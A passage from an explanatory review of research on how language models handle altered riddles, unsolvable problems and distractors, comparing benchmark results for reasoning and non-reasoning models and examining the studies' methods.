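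Larger models had a similar pattern. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 got 35.3% of the originals right with 7 billion parameters and 66.2% with 14 billion. Its accuracy on the altered problems rose only from 13.2% to 18.9%, so the gap between the two sets more than doubled. Across all the models, those that did better on the originals also tended to do slightly better on the altered problems (a correlation of 0.72).

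### Problems without a solution

No model recognized more than 14% of the unsolvable problems. One such problem is which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. R1 recognized 5 cases in 160 attempts, the same number as V3. The two models with a thinking mode recognized fewer cases when it was on. Claude's count fell from 17 to 4 and Gemini's from 17 to 7.

These results fit the idea that training on solvable problems teaches a model always to produce an answer. They also explain why Claude scored slightly lower overall with thinking on. On the altered problems that do have a solution, Claude got 31% right in either mode, Gemini improved from 24% to 29% with thinking on, and R1 got 28% compared with V3's 23%. Reasoning helped a little in two of these three pairs and made no difference in the other.

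### Image problems

The image problems are mostly based on famous optical illusions. One picture consists of identical shaded diamonds that together appear to get darker from top to bottom. The original question is whether the whole picture appears to get darker in that direction, and the answer is yes. The altered question is whether each diamond does, and the answer is no, because each one gets darker from bottom to top.

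Models lost an average of 35 points on these pairs. OpenAI's models had some of the highest scores on the originals and the lowest on the altered versions: o1 fell from 90.2% to 18.6% and GPT-4o from 87.0% to 14.7%. Yan and colleagues read the replies and found that OpenAI's models were more likely to name the illusion. They suggest that recalling background knowledge, which usually helps, can make a model miss the detail that matters.

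Most of the image questions offer two choices, so a model that guessed would get about half right. GPT-4o got only 20.4% of the altered versions right on the subset with answers that are easy to check. As with the memo trap, a score that far below guessing suggests the model was giving the famous answer.

### Warnings and worked examples

A model might recite the original answer because it treats the change as a typing error and answers the question the user seems to have meant. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a warning that the problem was correct as written and the model should follow its literal meaning. Accuracy on the altered problems rose by only about 5 points on average, and accuracy on the originals fell by about 3.

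The effect on the altered problems varied by model. o1 improved from 29.9% to 41.0% and GPT-4.5 from 26.6% to 37.2%, but R1 improved only from 22.7% to 26.3%. V3 rose to 27.3%, overtaking R1, the reasoning model built from it. Treating the alterations as typing errors and silently correcting them may therefore explain part of o1's low score but little of R1's.

The researchers also tried showing the model a solved example first. The next table gives the average improvement on the altered problems for nine of the leading models.

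| Added to the prompt | Average improvement (points) |
|---|---|
| The original problem with its solution | 5.2 |
| The original problem with its solution, plus the warning | 12.5 |
| One other altered problem with its solution | 3.8 |
| Five other altered problems with their solutions | 10.3 |

o1 scored highest, at 49.4%, when given the original problem and the warning. R1 never scored above 29%. By contrast, in Google's 2022 experiments, one solved example with its reasoning more than doubled the largest PaLM model's accuracy on the memo trap. That example showed the model exactly what to do, but an example from RoR-Bench shows only that some problems contain a change, so the model still has to find the change in the next one.

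Warnings had more effect on the unsolvable problems, especially for models without reasoning training. When given both the warning and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 recognized 58.1% of the unsolvable problems and GPT-4o 46.9%, compared with 41.3% for o1 and 11.3% for R1.

Yan and colleagues considered whether models make these errors because they give too little attention to the changed words. They put a long, irrelevant Chinese poem before the problems and found no consistent change in accuracy, so they think attention is probably not the cause. This is weak evidence, because a distraction before the problem may not change how the model divides its attention within it. They mainly think that models apply solution methods learned from familiar problems too widely, and also that models defer too much to what users usually mean.

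### Phantom Recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. They tested eleven models, six commercial and five small open ones, and told them to reason step by step before answering. In one original puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that two collide is three in four. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still answered three in four.

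That wording is odd enough to look like a mistake. One model's output included the interpretation "randomly pick a direction", a reasonable guess about what a user meant. In another altered puzzle, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended puzzles to limit the possible answers. For this one, they asked whether it was more likely that the dog was bald or that the river was frozen.

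The table gives accuracy on the altered versions. The last column gives accuracy with a stricter prompt, for which results by model were published only for the five open models.

| Model | Correct (of 149) | Accuracy | With stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% | |
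| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% | |
| Phi-4 | 48 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% | |
| InternLM | 40 | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 22.1% | 27.5% |

The small Qwen model's score is surprising because it beat GPT-4o by 20 points here, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 came last on RoR-Bench's altered problems, 8 points behind GPT-4o. At least one of the two tests must measure something besides a general tendency to recite.

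Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compare the commercial models in pairs from the same company, labeling one model in each pair "thinking" and the other "non-thinking". The labels are misleading because each pair consists of two different models, not one model in two modes.

| Pair | Difference (points) | Only the "thinking" model right | Only the other right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | 30.2 | 48 | 3 |
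| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | 10.1 | 33 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0 | 37 | 25 |

The last two columns show how consistent each advantage was. GPT-4o solved only three puzzles that o3 missed, so o3's lead is clear. Claude's split was 37 to 25, which could easily arise by chance, and the Gemini result is borderline. All three results are less certain than they would be if the puzzles were independent, because a model that gets one altered ant puzzle wrong is likely to get the other versions wrong too.

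Phantom Recall, by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, states that models did much worse than people on the altered puzzles, but it reports no score for people solving them. The human results in its chart come from three people who marked the models' answers. The comparison may well be right, since people solved most of the altered riddles in the study by Fascendini and colleagues. Phantom Recall describes accuracy on the 25 original puzzles as near-perfect without giving figures for each model. If every model solved nearly all of them, the gap between original and altered puzzles would be about 40 percentage points for o3 and 70 for GPT-4o.

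The stricter prompt tells the model to read the problem twice, show each step and check the answer against the question. It also forbids memorized solutions and "standard" interpretations, and lets the model reply that information is missing. The five open models improved by 4.7 to 10.1 points, and the commercial models by about 10%. The researchers developed the prompt by testing drafts on benchmark problems and adding a rule for each kind of failure. If those problems included the ones used for the final scores, the improvement on new puzzles would probably be smaller.

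### Why the three tests disagree

GPT-4o's accuracy on altered problems was fairly similar in all three tests, but the reasoning models' accuracy was not.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpuzzles (all 97) | 19.6% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 74.2% |
| RoR-Bench (text) | 21.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% | Not tested |
| Phantom Recall | 29.5% | Not tested | Not tested | 59.7% |

Both groups tested the December 2024 version of o1, so a difference in version can't explain why it did twice as well on Unpuzzles as on RoR-Bench. The unsolvable problems in RoR-Bench explain a little of the gap, since o1's accuracy there rises from 29.9% to 34% without them.

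Scoring also explains part of the difference. On Unpuzzles, people marked the final answers, and o1 got credit for six that contained reasoning from the original puzzle. On RoR-Bench, GPT-4o judged the answers and marked one wrong if the model mentioned the change but then assumed the usual problem. Yan and colleagues checked GPT-4o's marks on 314 of o1's answers by hand and found 20 that were arguable, including one clear mistake. If all 20 were for altered problems and the answers deserved credit, o1 would still score only about 43%.

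GPT-4o was the least accurate of four models that Malek and colleagues tried as judges on their own altered puzzles, and automatic marking tended to underestimate performance. Yan and colleagues had a similar problem at first with GPT-4o as their judge, because it questioned the altered problems even when given the correct answers. They fixed this by instructing it not to question the answer key. They also rescored some models on a subset of problems with easily checked answers. On the altered versions of these problems, R1 led V3 by 13.5 points (37.4% to 23.9%), compared with 3.9 points on the full set. Some of the benefit of reasoning training may therefore disappear when problems have open-ended answers.

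Language seems less important than it first appears. o1 got 86% of the originals right in Chinese, about the same as on the English Unpuzzles, so it could evidently handle problems in Chinese. Ernie 4.5 and Hunyuan Turbo-S, two models from Chinese companies, got only about 20% of the altered versions right. But in Chinese, a very small edit can change a problem. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other, and the question is when they meet. Changing a single character makes them drive away from each other, so they never meet. English needs several words for this, and a natural translation, "in opposite directions", could describe either version. o1 still failed when Yan and colleagues specified in English that the eastern car drove east and the western car west.

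The kind of change is therefore probably the largest factor. Most of the Unpuzzles edits make a hard problem trivial, so a model that works through the text has a good chance of finding the answer. RoR-Bench adds an unusual condition to easy problems, and a model that ignores the condition can still get a plausible number from the standard method. Some of the conditions are also open to dispute. In one problem, a police officer running at 5 m/s chases a thief who is 100 meters ahead and runs at 3 m/s, and catches the thief after 50 seconds. In the altered version, the thief hasn't noticed the officer, and the expected answer is 20 seconds. That assumes an unsuspecting thief stands still, which the problem doesn't state.

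Within each test, the size of the gain depends mostly on which models are compared. The largest gains come from comparing GPT-4o with o1 or o3, which may differ from it in much more than reasoning training. Turning thinking on in the same model changes scores less. On RoR-Bench's altered problems, it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.8 points and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2.4. In Phantom Recall, Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8 points, but on Unpuzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off had beaten Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 21 points.

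## How a reasoning model can notice the change and still answer wrongly

On Unpuzzles, most of o1's errors still contained material from the original puzzles. We can't tell how this happens from a final answer alone. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published *On Jagged AGI*, a blog post with another altered surgeon riddle. A boy who has been in a car accident arrives at the emergency room, the surgeon says "I can operate on this boy!", and the question is how this is possible. There is nothing to explain, but o3 answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. It may have missed that the original riddle's "can't" had become "can", or it may have taken the change for a typing error. One reader compared the reply to the way AI silently corrects his typos. The post doesn't include the reasoning trace, which might have shown whether o3 noticed the change.

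### Four routes to an error

The table lists four ways a reasoning model can go wrong, each with an invented trace for a version of the trolley problem in which the five people are already dead.

| Route | Invented trace |
|---|---|
| Omission: the trace never restates the changed premise | Five people will die unless I pull the lever, and one will die if I do. Pull it. |
| Dismissal: the trace mentions the change but treats it as a mistake | It says the five are already dead. The user must mean that they are about to die. Pull it. |
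| Reversal: the trace solves the altered problem, then returns to the known answer | The five are dead, so pulling saves nobody. But this is the trolley problem, and the usual answer is to pull. Pull it. |
| Overcomplication: the trace looks for hidden difficulty in an easy question | The five are dead, but it can't be that simple. Perhaps the bodies would derail the trolley and kill the passengers. Pull it. |

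A real trace can combine several of these.

### Traces that leave the change out

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, a study from the Korean university KAIST, gives a rough idea of how common omission is. Each model answered 164 altered problems 16 times each. The problems were the 80 PuzzleTrivial puzzles and 84 mathematics problems from the AIME and MATH500 collections. GPT-4o-mini compared the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution to judge whether the model had taken in the problem's conditions.

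The table gives results for the puzzles. The last column is the accuracy of only those responses that passed GPT-4o-mini's check.

| Model | Accuracy | Passed the check | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off | 67.7% | 84.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking on | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking off | 64.5% | 86.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking on | 38.0% | 97.4% | 38.5% |
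| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0% | 80.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6% | 97.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 73.3% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 52.8% | 79.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 65.9% | 94.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 65.6% | 94.1% | 69.4% |

Accuracy fell sharply in both Qwen3 models and Claude when thinking was on. The differences for Gemini and between V3 and R1 were within the margin of error. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ scored higher than its base model, Qwen2.5 32B (38.4% versus 30.2%).

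R1 and the two Qwen3 models with thinking on passed the check at least 96% of the time. Even if every response that failed it was also wrong, omission would explain only about 6% of these models' errors. For Claude with thinking on, it could explain up to 43%. But a response passes if any part of it resembles any step of the correct solution, so a trace could pass without mentioning the changed condition. The table leaves out OpenAI's reasoning models because their traces are hidden, so the judge can read only the final reply.

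The study also describes "partial instruction attention", in which a model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones. This resembles omission, but clear published traces of omission on altered riddles are hard to find.

The mathematics results deserve less weight, because three of the six sample problems in the paper are faulty. One answer key lists *x* = −1 as a solution to an equation with *x*² − 1 in the denominator, which makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of an expression that can be as small as 1/84. The third problem asks for the least value of a sum that has none, because one term can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. A model that answered these correctly would be marked wrong. The sample puzzles are sounder, although one asks for the fewest inspections needed to find a scroll whose position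 is already known, and the expected answer is one instead of zero.

### Changes dismissed as mistakes

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* has the clearest examples of dismissal. One alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each adult pair produces a new pair every month. The starting pair is now "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A model without reasoning got this right. A reasoning model rejected that interpretation as "trivial", treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile and gave the usual Fibonacci growth.

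In another example, the prompt resembles the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, but includes a statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. It is reasonable to guess that a user who wrote "can" meant "can't", but a whole sentence ruling out the puzzle is very unlikely to be a typo.

Telling Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, that the altered AIME problems contained no typos raised its accuracy from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6% across three versions of the note, so most of the errors remained. The warning in RoR-Bench also had a modest effect. This suggests that mistaking the change for a typo causes only some of the errors, although a model that dismisses the changed condition might dismiss the note too.

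### Right answers that the model abandons

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which Claude Opus 4 finds the right answer and then gives it up. In the prompt, the user has a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability that they were gifts. A friend thinks it highly unlikely that there are more than 38 games and highly likely that the number is even. The question is how many games the user has.

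With thinking off, Claude answered 2, which is correct. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it answered 26. Early in its reasoning, Claude considered that the user may just have two games, but then suggested that the percentages "might be hinting at something more complex". It multiplied 13 by 2 to get 26, which is even and less than 38. Later it returned to the simple interpretation, then abandoned it again.

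Claude gives up the right answer here, but not for a memorized one, because 26 is not a famous answer. It seems more likely to have overcomplicated the problem. A published trace in which a model solves an altered riddle and then goes back to the original's answer would be better evidence, but there doesn't seem to be a clear one.

### Hidden difficulty in easy questions

The question about the games comes from a larger test of whether irrelevant details make models miscount. Each prompt describes two items, such as an apple and an orange, along with one to five distractors, and the model has to say how many items there are. The answer is always 2. Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors and 2,500 with snippets of Python code.

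They varied the length of reasoning in two main ways. In one, they gave Claude and the open models a token budget and set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high. In the other, they set no budget, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer.

| Distractors and method | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
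|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, set budget | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable, near 100% | No clear trend |
| Mathematics, ranked by length | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | Slight fall, stayed above 92% | 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Python, set budget | Nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose, but stayed below Claude | No significant change |
| Python, ranked by length | Smaller fall | Mixed | Roughly stable |

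According to the paper's summary, OpenAI's o-series models (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) resist distractors. That holds for mathematical distractors. With Python distractors, the models did better when they reasoned for longer, but their accuracy was still lower than Claude's reduced accuracy.

Other distractors lowered accuracy by 2 points at most. These were remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases and AI, including a claim that 90% of models agree with a user who thinks the total is 4. The models seem to go wrong mainly when the extra material looks like something to calculate with.

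Another test, of 812 questions, is closer to altered riddles and presents trivial questions in the style of famous paradoxes. One question is based on the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. It states that "in a room of *n* people" there is a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Google DeepMind put a question of this kind on a recruitment page in February 2025 to screen out applicants who used language models.

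Models often began their traces by naming the paradox, for example "This problem resembles the Birthday Paradox", and then tried its complicated solution. Claude Opus 4 and R1 also became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets. o3 did better when a question contained more distractors. Gema and colleagues think the distractors made the paradox harder to recognize, so o3 answered the actual question. They conclude that o-series models overfit to familiar framings, applying a framing's usual solution even when the question doesn't need it.

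That explanation is plausible, but several irrelevant statements might also signal to a model that most of the prompt doesn't matter. The wording is also strange, and a person might assume that "how many rooms" was a mistake for "how many people". When o3 had no set budget, its accuracy was about the same in its shorter and longer responses, so long reasoning did not cause its problem with familiar framings.

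### Whether longer reasoning causes the errors

Ranking responses by length can't show that length causes errors, because a model may write more when it is confused. R1's drop from 70% to 30% appeared only in this comparison. On logic-grid puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer responses, but four of them improved when the researchers raised the budget. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) has the same weakness because it also ranked responses by length. It found that once the prompts contained distractors, longer responses were less accurate for every model and test.

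The evidence for Claude is stronger because its accuracy on the counting questions also fell when the researchers set larger thinking budgets. Gema and colleagues told the models in capital letters that they had to use all their thinking tokens, which might itself suggest that a question is hard. When they instead told the models that they didn't need to use the whole budget, Claude's accuracy still fell as the budget grew.

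*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* tests this more directly by stopping Qwen3 32B after a fixed number of tokens, adding a sentence saying that the model must answer now, and letting it finish.

| Token limit | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

The original problems are hard and need long working, so accuracy on them rises as expected. The fall on the altered problems is more revealing, because more room to reason should not make a problem harder. Accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems also fell, from 42.0% at the shortest limit to 30.6% with no limit. Faulty answer keys could distort these figures, especially if longer reasoning led the model to correct answers that the keys count as wrong.

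The study also measures each trace's contamination ratio, which is the share of paragraphs closer in meaning to the original problem's solution than to the altered problem's. A program makes the comparison by converting each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Accuracy hardly changed up to a ratio of about 0.4 and then dropped sharply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, contamination tended to increase as the trace went on, which fits the idea that a model can start with the changed problem and drift back to the familiar one.

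Longer reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini got 26.5% of the altered MATH500 problems right at its low reasoning setting and 38.5% at its high one. Gema and colleagues also ran the memo trap, and their appendix is one of the few sources of results for models from 2025. On that test, o3 and o4-mini did better with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with thinking on than off, but reasoning longer made no further difference.

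### Missing and contradictory premises

When a problem has no valid answer, a model has to notice the flaw and then stop and report it. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model noticed the flaw but did not stop and report it. A recipe uses 200 mL of milk, with 60% going into the batter and the rest split equally between frosting and glaze. The problem states that the frosting uses 70 mL and asks how much goes into the glaze. This is contradictory, because an equal split of the remaining 80 mL would give the frosting 40 mL, not 70. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 soon wrote that this was confusing but went on for more than 29,000 tokens. When instructed to avoid such traps, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens.

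DNR Bench ("Don't Reason Bench") has 150 prompts with flawed, unanswerable or needlessly complicated questions. The table gives the percentage of correct responses within 1,000 tokens, first without and then with instructions on how to handle such questions. The totals combine all five prompt categories.

| Model | Flawed mathematics (25) | Unanswerable (50) | All prompts (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
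| GPT-4o | 16%, then 68% | 42%, then 98% | 59%, then 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 0%, then 4% | 12%, then 82% | 40%, then 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0%, then 76% | 0%, then 20% | 1%, then 49% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 2% | 1%, then 3% |

These scores mostly reflect the token limit. With instructions and no limit, R1 and o3-mini did better on average than GPT-4o. The researchers built the benchmark from prompts that made advanced models reason too much or make mistakes, and they used GPT-4o's response length as the baseline. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that reasoning models waste effort on flawed questions, but not that they are worse at detecting the flaws.

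In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) created 1,129 flawed mathematics problems by making small edits to ordinary ones. They found that reasoning models were often better at detecting the flaws. In one original problem, a man spends two-thirds of his $6,000 salary on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves $800. In the flawed version, he donates three-quarters of the rest, which leaves minus $200. A model got full marks for identifying and explaining the flaw, and half marks for a partial or vague explanation.

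R1 scored 81.5% and V3 59.4%, although they did about equally well on the original problems. GPT-4o scored 60.7%, and the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 scored 89.1%. R1 had helped write the flawed problems and V3 graded the answers, which might have favored DeepSeek's models, but that can't explain Grok's lead.

On RoR-Bench's unsolvable problems, by contrast, R1 was no better than V3. The difference may arise because working through the salary problem produces a negative number, which makes the flaw obvious, whereas the standard method often gives a plausible answer on RoR-Bench.

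Models that detected a flaw didn't always give a clear answer. Ma and colleagues counted phrases such as "rethink" and found that reasoning models used them far more often on the flawed problems, where their responses also became more repetitive. Most general and reasoning models had the basic knowledge to recognize that a phrase such as "there are 2.5 people" makes no sense when shown on its own. Asking for criticism raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 43.6% to 66.9% and raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 from 63.1% to 69.5%, while accuracy on the original problems fell by about 1 to 2 points.

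### Doubts about reading traces

A reasoning trace may not show what really caused an answer. A model could pick the famous answer as soon as the riddle looks familiar, then justify it by writing that the change was a typo. Training that rewards only the final answer does little to prevent this.

In the experiment with token limits, stopping Qwen3 early changed many of its answers, so the later part of the trace must have had some influence on them. But the experiment doesn't show which sentences mattered. To find out, researchers could delete the sentence that calls the change a typo, let the model continue from that point and see whether its answer changes.

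Classifying the steps in a trace is also difficult. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had people label the steps in 50 responses to altered puzzles, then gave GPT-4o the same task. Its labels matched the human labels only 71% of the time. The responses came from small chat models, so the types of error found in them may not apply to reasoning models.

Accuracy alone, without any traces, shows that larger budgets hurt Claude on the counting questions, that Qwen3 did worse on PuzzleTrivial with thinking on, and that R1 detected more flawed mathematics problems than V3. The idea that o3 overfits to familiar framings is an interpretation of its accuracy scores, and there is no visible trace to check it against. The evidence for dismissal and reversal comes mainly from traces that researchers chose as illustrations. These traces show that dismissal and reversal can precede a wrong answer, but not how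 often they do.

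## Models of 2026 with thinking off and on

Many recent models can run with thinking on or off, but few published studies test one model on the same altered problems in both settings. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from comparing different models, and researchers don't always know which of them had thinking on. In June 2026, Fascendini and colleagues reported results for nine models that they believed had thinking off.

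### Nine models on 30 riddles

The researchers removed the trick from each of 30 riddles by changing a few words. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish and get one each, so there are four people, and the memorized answer of three would leave one fish over.

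Each model answered all 60 riddles ten times. The 100 human participants each wrote answers to three originals and three altered riddles, with no time limit. Under the permissive answer key, the models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles, while the humans scored 50.5% and 80.5%.

The paper reports two sets of accuracy figures for each model. The table uses the raw percentages, which appear beside the memorization test results. The other set comes from a regression that adjusts for each riddle's difficulty. In that set, accuracy on the altered riddles is 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

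| Model (June 2026) | Original | Altered | Paired gap (points) | Riddles reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 | 27% |
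| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 | 43% |

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did no better on the altered riddles than GPT-4.1, released about a year earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to beat the human average on them.

A language model also labeled each answer as literal or inventive, counting an answer as inventive if it relied on wordplay, a double meaning or some other trick. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% were inventive. That is an upper limit on the share that were recitation errors, because inventive answers also include new tricks that a model made up. By the paper's regression estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 gave inventive answers to the altered riddles about 78% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 3%.

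The prompt asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation. With thinking off, a model that follows this order answers before writing any reasoning, so these scores may be lower than the same models would get if they could work through the riddle first.

A few items are also debatable. One altered riddle asks when Christmas ends, and the only accepted answer is December 25. A model that answered early January, the traditional end of the season, would be marked wrong. Because there are only 30 pairs, a few such items could shift a model's score by several points, but not by the 51 points that separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from Claude Opus 4.6.

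### Which models were thinking

Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the nine models used a thinking mode. They turned it off for Qwen because its responses kept timing out, and left the other models at their default settings, including temperature.

For the two Gemini models, the statement conflicts with Google's documentation. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, an undated guide for developers, users cannot turn thinking off in either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* covers the same preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that the researchers tested, and lists its default thinking level as "high". Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusts how much it thinks for each request. Google's system returns a summary of the model's thoughts only if the developer requests one, so the researchers could easily have received ordinary-looking replies and assumed that the models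 had not used thinking.

The best score in the study therefore almost certainly came from a model using its highest thinking setting. This makes the comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 much less informative about the models themselves. Both had memorized the same number of riddles, but one could reason before answering and the other apparently could not.

Thinking can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also had thinking on and scored 47.0%, close to the 46.0% average of the seven non-Gemini models. It may have done little thinking because the riddles looked easy, or Google may have improved the model's training in the year between the two versions. The study did not run Claude Opus 4.6 on the same riddles with thinking on, which would have been a better test than comparing models from different companies.

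### Memorization and model size

The memorization test, which gave models the first 40% of each riddle and had them complete it, helps explain the pattern in the table. Models that reproduced more riddles did better on the originals (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). They also tended to do worse on the altered versions, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three models that reproduced 10% or less of the riddles scored between 50% and 57% on the altered versions, and the five others scored between 35% and 47%.

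Nine models from different companies are too few to separate the effect of memorization from that of their other differences. The 24% drop in the odds of solving an altered riddle, described in the first section, is better evidence because the regression behind it controlled for each model's overall ability and each riddle's overall difficulty.

That effect is moderate. If a model had a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle, recalling the original one standard deviation better would reduce that chance to about 43%. On an original riddle, the same improvement in recall would raise an 85% chance to about 89%. Verbatim recall is also an incomplete measure of what a model knows. Qwen reproduced only one riddle almost word for word but closely paraphrased many others, and a model can make a recitation error if it remembers only the answer.

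Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 look like a case of inverse scaling. Haiku scored 23 points lower than Opus on the originals and 23 points higher on the altered riddles, and it reproduced far fewer riddles. The gap on the altered riddles is unlikely to be due to chance, since the regression's 95% intervals, 20% to 43% for Opus and 48% to 74% for Haiku, don't overlap.

This resembles the memo trap results of 2022, but those compared models within the same family. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 belong to different generations and may have had quite different training after their initial training on text prediction. Anthropic has not published the size of either. The other models in the table show no trend with size. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, had almost identical scores on both kinds of riddle, although Qwen uses only 17 billion of its parameters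 for each token.

The results are consistent with larger models memorizing more and therefore reciting more when they have to answer immediately. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score suggests that a model can overcome this, probably with the help of thinking. But the study did not vary size alone or thinking alone.

### Whether long answers hurt larger models

Hakim (2026) argues for a different explanation of inverse scaling in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, namely that larger models make mistakes by writing too much. The April 2026 paper covers 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems (7.7%).

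Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small models and four larger ones and asked for a brief answer. In a third prompt, Hakim asked for the answer alone.

| Prompt (April 2026) | Small models | Larger models | Small models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

The larger models improved by 26 points with the brief prompt, and their typical answer shortened from 197 tokens to 78. Both groups did worse when they could give no reasoning, so Hakim concludes that some reasoning helps but that larger models do too much of it.

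Part of the improvement has a simpler explanation. In the standard version of the multiple-choice tests, the prompt was only the question followed by "Answer:". A program searched the reply for a phrase such as "The answer is (A)" or a single letter in the last sentence, and marked the reply wrong if it found neither. A large model that explained the right answer in its own words could get no credit. The brief prompt told models to give the letter. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, small models led by 71 points under the standard prompt, which looks more like a marking problem than a failure to reason. Hakim checked 200 random replies and found the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but misread replies would be concentrated in the 115 problems where large models appeared to fail.

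Because of how Hakim chose the 115 problems, they will also include some where the large models did badly by chance, and almost any new prompt would raise the large models' scores on those. The most striking result, in which the larger models overtook the small ones, comes from only 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems. On the reading test, the brief prompt did not narrow the gap.

Hakim's explanation also doesn't fit the riddles well. Claude Opus 4.6 got two-thirds of the altered riddles wrong even though Fascendini and colleagues limited every model to one answer and one sentence. Hakim's study used only unaltered problems and compared the length of visible answers, not thinking modes. The experiments that changed the thinking budget of Claude and Qwen3 are still the closer evidence on long reasoning.

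### Medical questions that punish habit

*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, January 2026) gives stronger support to reasoning training. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions, each containing a cue for a routine medical response and a detail that makes that response wrong. The researchers describe choosing the routine response as a form of the Einstellung effect, a comparison cpldcpu also made for *Misguided Attention*.

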